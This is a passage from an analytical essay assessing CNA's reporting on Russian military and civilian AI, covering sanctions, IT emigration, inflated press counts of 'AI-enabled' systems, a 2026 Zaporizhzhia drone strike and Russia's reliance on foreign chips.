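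Huawei pulled back even though it was already under US sanctions. That is also a reason to doubt a hopeful item in Issue 45, which suggested that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC might take the orders TSMC had refused, on the grounds that SMIC was already under US sanctions and had nothing more to fear. A firmer sign of Chinese help was an agreement between the Russian company Kraftway and China's YMTC to make memory controller chips together from 2023.

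Russian universities lost partners almost at once. The day after the invasion began, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its partnership with Skoltech, a technology university outside Moscow. The partnership dated from 2011 and had nine joint projects under way. At the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), 2,592 staff, students and graduates signed an open letter calling the war "senseless and outrageous". The letter's publisher later removed their names to protect them. In August the United States sanctioned both Skoltech and MIPT. Experts expected Skoltech to lose its place in an international body that sets standards for mobile networks, because the body could no longer accept its fees.

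Some foreign companies kept ties with Russia. Samsung's training programme there finished its academic year with about 500 graduates from 26 universities, 18 per cent of them on the AI track, and planned a student competition for the autumn.

### Emigration

Many of the people who might have developed replacements for foreign technology were leaving. One item in Issue 37 reports that about 70,000 IT workers left in February alone. Another gives that figure as a minimum for February and March together, which is more plausible. In May a Russian demographer estimated that about 150,000 people had left since the war started, but the newsletter's item does not give the number who worked in IT.

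Several senior managers at Yandex moved to Israel, and its founder, Arkady Volozh, was negotiating to split off some projects and run them abroad. Issue 45 lists "drones" among these projects, probably meaning self-driving cars, since Russian commonly uses the same word for both.

The government offered IT workers cheap mortgages and deferment from military service. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind the Wagner mercenary group, proposed that anyone leaving for a job with a foreign company should need permission from the FSB, the security service. The digital ministry and the deputy prime minister in charge of the sector opposed the idea, and critics feared it would drive more people out.

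Officials then announced that most of the emigrants had come back. In late May the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, put the share at about 85 per cent, which the analysts wrote they could not confirm. IT vacancies fell by a quarter in March while applications rose by 15 per cent. The analysts attributed this to the departures, but emigration alone would reduce the number of applicants. Foreign companies closing their offices and projects being frozen, which the analysts also mentioned, explain the figures better. AI specialists were still scarce, with at most two applicants for each job compared with three in IT generally.

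### The 2022 retrospective

The analysts drew these reports together in a September 2022 retrospective, presented as their own reflections and not as a sourced study. They judged that reconnaissance drones had let Russia use its contours "with some effectiveness", but that heavy drone losses had left gaps in its view of the battlefield. Russia still lacked long-range combat drones, and its possible purchase of some from Iran pointed to deeper problems in producing its own. It had used demining UGVs only sporadically, and the analysts noted a lack of combat UGVs and autonomous naval vehicles.

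The most important finding was that open sources had not identified any use of AI or machine learning in Russian operations in Ukraine, despite the military's pre-war interest in it. "AI and Autonomy in Russia" added that AI is hard to see from outside. For instance, a video of a strike can look the same whether a person or a program picked the target. The lack of evidence therefore did not rule out that Russia was using AI.

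The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, came to a similar view in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. The piece responded to a March 2022 *Wired* story about the KUB, a small drone that crashes into its target and explodes. The story had raised fears because the manufacturer claimed that the drone could identify targets with AI. The newsletter had covered the KUB in Issue 32 without mentioning AI. It gave the drone's speed and flight time and reported that the Russian military had not yet received it.

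In the retrospective, the analysts called the outlook for the technology sector as a whole "bleak". Emigration had become far worse, the government's incentives had not worked, and sanctions and the fear of them had cut most of the foreign ties that Russia had been proud of a year earlier. The analysts expected AI companies to depend more and more on the state and large corporations, perhaps with help from China. They now believed the war had pushed any hope of matching the United States or China much further into the future. But the government was still paying for AI training and research, and in the same month it opened a national centre to carry out its AI strategy.

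## Who used it and how its judgments have held up

The JAIC, which paid for CNA's research, is its best-documented user. In June 2021 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then the JAIC's director, cited the 2021 report in an email to *National Defense*, a US defence industry magazine. There is much less evidence that anyone used the newsletter itself.

### Notices and citations

The Naval Postgraduate School, which educates US military officers, shared Issue 23 with a download link and nine highlights, including a $100 million fund for AI start-ups, compulsory AI courses at Moscow State University and the training of officers to command units with autonomous systems. The notice brought the newsletter to the school's staff and students, but it doesn't show whether or how they used it.

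The Pentagon also has a service that collects technical information for defence researchers, the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC). In May 2021 DSIAC republished CNA's announcement of the report by Edmonds and colleagues. In it, CNA recommended the earlier newsletters too and called the report the first major US study of its subject. DSIAC also advertised a talk by Bendett and pointed its audience to the report.

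Scholars have cited the report sparingly. Nadibaidze (2022) cites it once in the more than one hundred notes to *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, and cites no issue of the newsletter there. The citation supports a passage on why Russia had set itself firmer goals for military AI: rapid progress in civilian AI, developments in the United States, and the chance to test uncrewed machines in Syria. Nadibaidze worked mostly from the same kinds of Russian press reports, speeches and military journals that CNA used.

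She also cites a paper by Fink and a study that Bendett co-wrote for Chatham House, a London think tank, so some of the team's research reached her through other publications. The Chatham House study credits its table of drones to the 2021 report. Bendett worked on both, so this reuse tells us little about outside readers.

An academic chapter on Russian defence AI, finished in early 2024, cites the report twice, on the National Defence Management Centre and on the range of work planned for drones. It cites the 2022 retrospective once, on official efforts to keep specialists in the country, and doesn't cite any issue of the newsletter.

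### How 151 table rows became an "armada"

*Algorithmic Warfare* (Tadjdeh, 2021) reported an email in which Groen said that the 2021 report had identified more than 150 AI-enabled military systems in various stages of development. The figure matches the 151 rows of an appendix in which Edmonds and colleagues listed Russian systems "incorporating AI or autonomy". Each row gives a stage of development, based on what manufacturers, military personnel and journalists had announced. The table below counts an entry that falls between two stages at the earlier one.

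| Stage, as CNA defined it | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research: someone has announced a project | 13 | A line of MiG combat drones that the company had never shown |
| Prototype in development or field tests | 68 | Grom, the drone meant to fly with crewed aircraft |
| Fielded prototype: a few machines in more rigorous tests | 38 | Marker |
| Accepted by the military and entering production | 32 | Orlan-10 |
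| Total | 151 | |

Only about one entry in five had reached production. Counting a naval mine that appears twice only once leaves exactly 150 entries, but some cover several models, so "more than 150" is a fair count. The term "AI-enabled" is more questionable, because a mention of AI or autonomous activity was enough to get a system onto the list. For the Orlan-10 drone, the only entry in the AI or autonomy column is tactical reconnaissance, which is a task rather than a kind of AI. The list also includes a remotely operated underwater vehicle, research on quantum computing, a drone for oil and gas companies and another for rescuing people from burning buildings.

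Groen kept the point about stages of development but dropped "or autonomy" and the low threshold. The magazine then ran a headline about Russia expanding its "fleet" of AI-enabled weapons. Analytics India Magazine went further, writing that Russian defence "currently has" more than 150 such systems and calling them an "armada". *Newsweek* had treated the 2021 report similarly on the day it came out, in *Russia Is Building an Army of Robot Weapons* (O'Connor, 2021). A reader who saw only the headlines would not guess that many of these machines were experiments, or that some of those in production were ordinary remote-controlled drones.

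Tadjdeh's article is more balanced than its headline. The full text, which the American Security Council Foundation reposted, includes interviews with Edmonds and Bendett about Russia's weaknesses. Edmonds pointed again to the dominance of state-backed companies, and Bendett said the Skolkovo innovation centre near Moscow had largely failed to become a Russian Silicon Valley.

In the same article, Groen also made the comparison with the internet that CNA had taken from Gregory Allen, an official in Groen's office. Groen may have heard it directly from Allen rather than from CNA, but either way the report and the interview are not two independent judgments.

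### AI in combat

Bendett returned to the subject in May 2024 with CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West*. In the 2022 retrospective, CNA's analysts had found no public evidence that Russia was using AI in its operations in Ukraine. Twenty months later, Bendett wrote that it was often difficult to estimate whether the defence ministry had used AI-enabled weapons there. This is a small change, from finding no evidence of use to being unsure whether there had been any. Bendett was also milder about sanctions. The new report treated them as a possible obstacle to Russia's AI plans, whereas the retrospective had called the outlook for the whole technology sector bleak.

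In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, judged that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived. Both armies were adding some machine learning to their drones, but neither was using AI-controlled drones at scale.

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone was heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia when it hit a wall. The debris killed three civilians. According to Ukrainian investigators, whose findings *The New York Times* published on 24 August, operators sent the drone towards an area and its software picked the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting.

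The physical evidence is better than anything CNA had in 2022. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that the wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run AI software on board a machine. Investigators also found unencrypted object-recognition code, which showed what the drone was supposed to look for and so revealed far more than a video of a strike could. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that investigators also examined wrecks from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

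The code can show what a drone was able to recognise, but proving that no operator stepped in also requires evidence about the radio link during the flight. The many news stories about the strike all go back to one *New York Times* report, which relied on officials and experts from a country at war with Russia. Media around the world made a similar claim about a Turkish Kargu-2 drone, calling it the first "killer robot" after a United Nations report suggested in 2021 that it had attacked autonomously in Libya. Nadibaidze pointed out the following year that it was still unclear whether the drone had been operating autonomously at the time.

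Even so, Russia was probably letting software choose targets in at least some attacks by mid-2026. CNA's 2022 finding was right about the public evidence at the time, and the analysts never presented it as a forecast, but it is now out of date. The view that neither army was using such drones at scale may still hold, since the Zaporizhzhia drone was experimental.

Three items in the newsletter had pointed in this direction:

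- Issue 37, in the spring of 2022, covered the proposed catalogue of NATO equipment for drones, the closest match to the software in the wreckage. CNA's analysts had doubted that Russia could develop it soon. Four years is arguably not "soon", so they were roughly right about the timing.
- Issue 42 covered Zala drones with an automated control mode, at a time when jamming gave both armies a reason to want one.
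- Issue 45 covered Dronnitsa and its planned archive of drone footage. The organisers saw early that small, cheap drones and battlefield video belonged together, but no evidence connects the event to the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

A fourth item, Issue 32's report on Kronstadt's Molniya ("lightning") swarm drone, looks prophetic only because a different drone with the same name was used in the 2026 strike. The newsletter's reports on new aircraft mostly covered large companies' showpieces, while the AI that reached the battlefield came on a small drone with a computer made for the civilian market.

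The strike is also relevant to the argument about human control. In 2021 Russian diplomats told a United Nations group that they did not doubt the need for people to control machines, but also argued that autonomous weapons with adequate data could avoid some human mistakes. Around the same time, Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, announced that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight by themselves. Nadibaidze described this as a contradiction between what Russia told foreign and domestic audiences. Colonel Glukhov, the military lawyer whom CNA translated in 2022, had left open who should decide in an attack. If the Ukrainian account is correct, some Russian units have since let machines decide, and the strike missed a petrol station and killed three civilians.

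### Chips and software

CNA's analysts were right that Russia could not replace foreign hardware with its own. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, Kateryna Bondar identified 705 components from captured and crashed Russian drones that can support AI, such as processors, memory and sensors. More than half came from companies based in the United States, including about 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics.

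The analysts were less successful in judging what this dependence would mean. They expected sanctions to hold back the defence industry, but Russia kept obtaining the parts. The Nvidia computer from Zaporizhzhia is an example. The company does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes. The analysts likely misjudged this because a data centre needs thousands of powerful processors, which are hard to buy unnoticed, while a drone needs one small computer. The newsletter's many reports on stalled data centres and missing servers accurately reflected the troubles of Russian cloud companies but gave little indication of what a drone workshop could buy.

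China's role also differed from what the analysts expected. They had thought that Russian AI companies might come to depend on Chinese help. In Bondar's sample, Chinese companies supplied less than 9 per cent of the components and were not among the leading makers of onboard computers. This count may understate China's role because it goes by where a company has its headquarters, so an American chip that a Chinese dealer shipped to Russia still counts as American. It also has the same weakness as CNA's list of 151 systems, because a memory chip that could support AI may come from a drone that has none.

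Software was even harder to keep out. In 2023, *Kommersant* reported the Russian digital ministry's argument that sanctions had not complicated companies' AI work, because most of the algorithms were open for anyone to download and modify. The ministry admitted that foreign services had blocked some developers' accounts. Bondar's 2026 research also covers Russian adaptations of foreign open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and firms that serve both civilian and military customers. The newsletter had followed such firms from the start, but its wartime coverage of foreign technology focused on hardware, licences and companies leaving Russia.

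All this fits the 2021 report better than the 2022 retrospective. The 2021 report described Russia as a good user of other countries' inventions, and a Russian attack drone with an American computer is close to that description.

### Command systems

The 2021 report also predicted that AI would enter the Russian military through its automated control systems. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, another of Bondar's papers, finds that Russia no longer prioritizes building a single, comprehensive automated control system. Under pressure from the war, the armed forces have gradually moved towards software that units need at the front, including programs for managing drones.

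CNA had described the research and the official ambition correctly, but the war took development in another direction. The newsletter had reported signs of this in two small, practical tools, the reconnaissance-fire contour and the air defence officers' tablet with a target grid, but had not treated them as an alternative to the official plans.

### Money, people and the race with others

The retrospective's most pessimistic judgments were about the civilian sector, and the state's plans soon supported them. The 2019 AI roadmap called for 56.8 billion roubles of state money by 2024. Its replacement, published in December 2022, called for 24.6 billion by 2030, according to *Kommersant*. Planned funding from other sources fell from 334 billion roubles to 111 billion, and the forecast for the domestic market in AI-based technology fell from 160 billion to 14 billion. These were plans, not actual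 spending, but they show how far officials had lowered their expectations. Emigration also sped up again after Russia called up reservists on 21 September 2022, two weeks after Issue 45.

Some large projects continued. In August 2023, Moscow State University opened a supercomputer intended for training large AI models. The poor state of Russia's civilian AI sector also turned out to be a weak predictor of what the army could do, because a drone developer could adapt foreign software without a strong domestic AI industry.

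In a November 2026 interview for Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'*, Nadibaidze argued that calling the Zaporizhzhia drone a "killer robot" misses what matters about the strike. She also discussed systems that help commanders make decisions, such as Russia's Svod, which attract far less attention than a drone that picks its own target. She described how Russian weapons developers obtain Western chips and chatbots despite sanctions, and warned against exaggerating what Russia can do when reading its military journals and state media, a risk that CNA's list of 151 systems illustrates.

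CNA's analysts had compared Russia mainly with the United States and China, but the comparison with Ukraine was more important for the fighting itself. Nadibaidze thinks Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI, but that this doesn't make it less of a threat. In January 2022, a month before the invasion, she had similarly written that Russia did not need the most advanced AI to be an influential military power.
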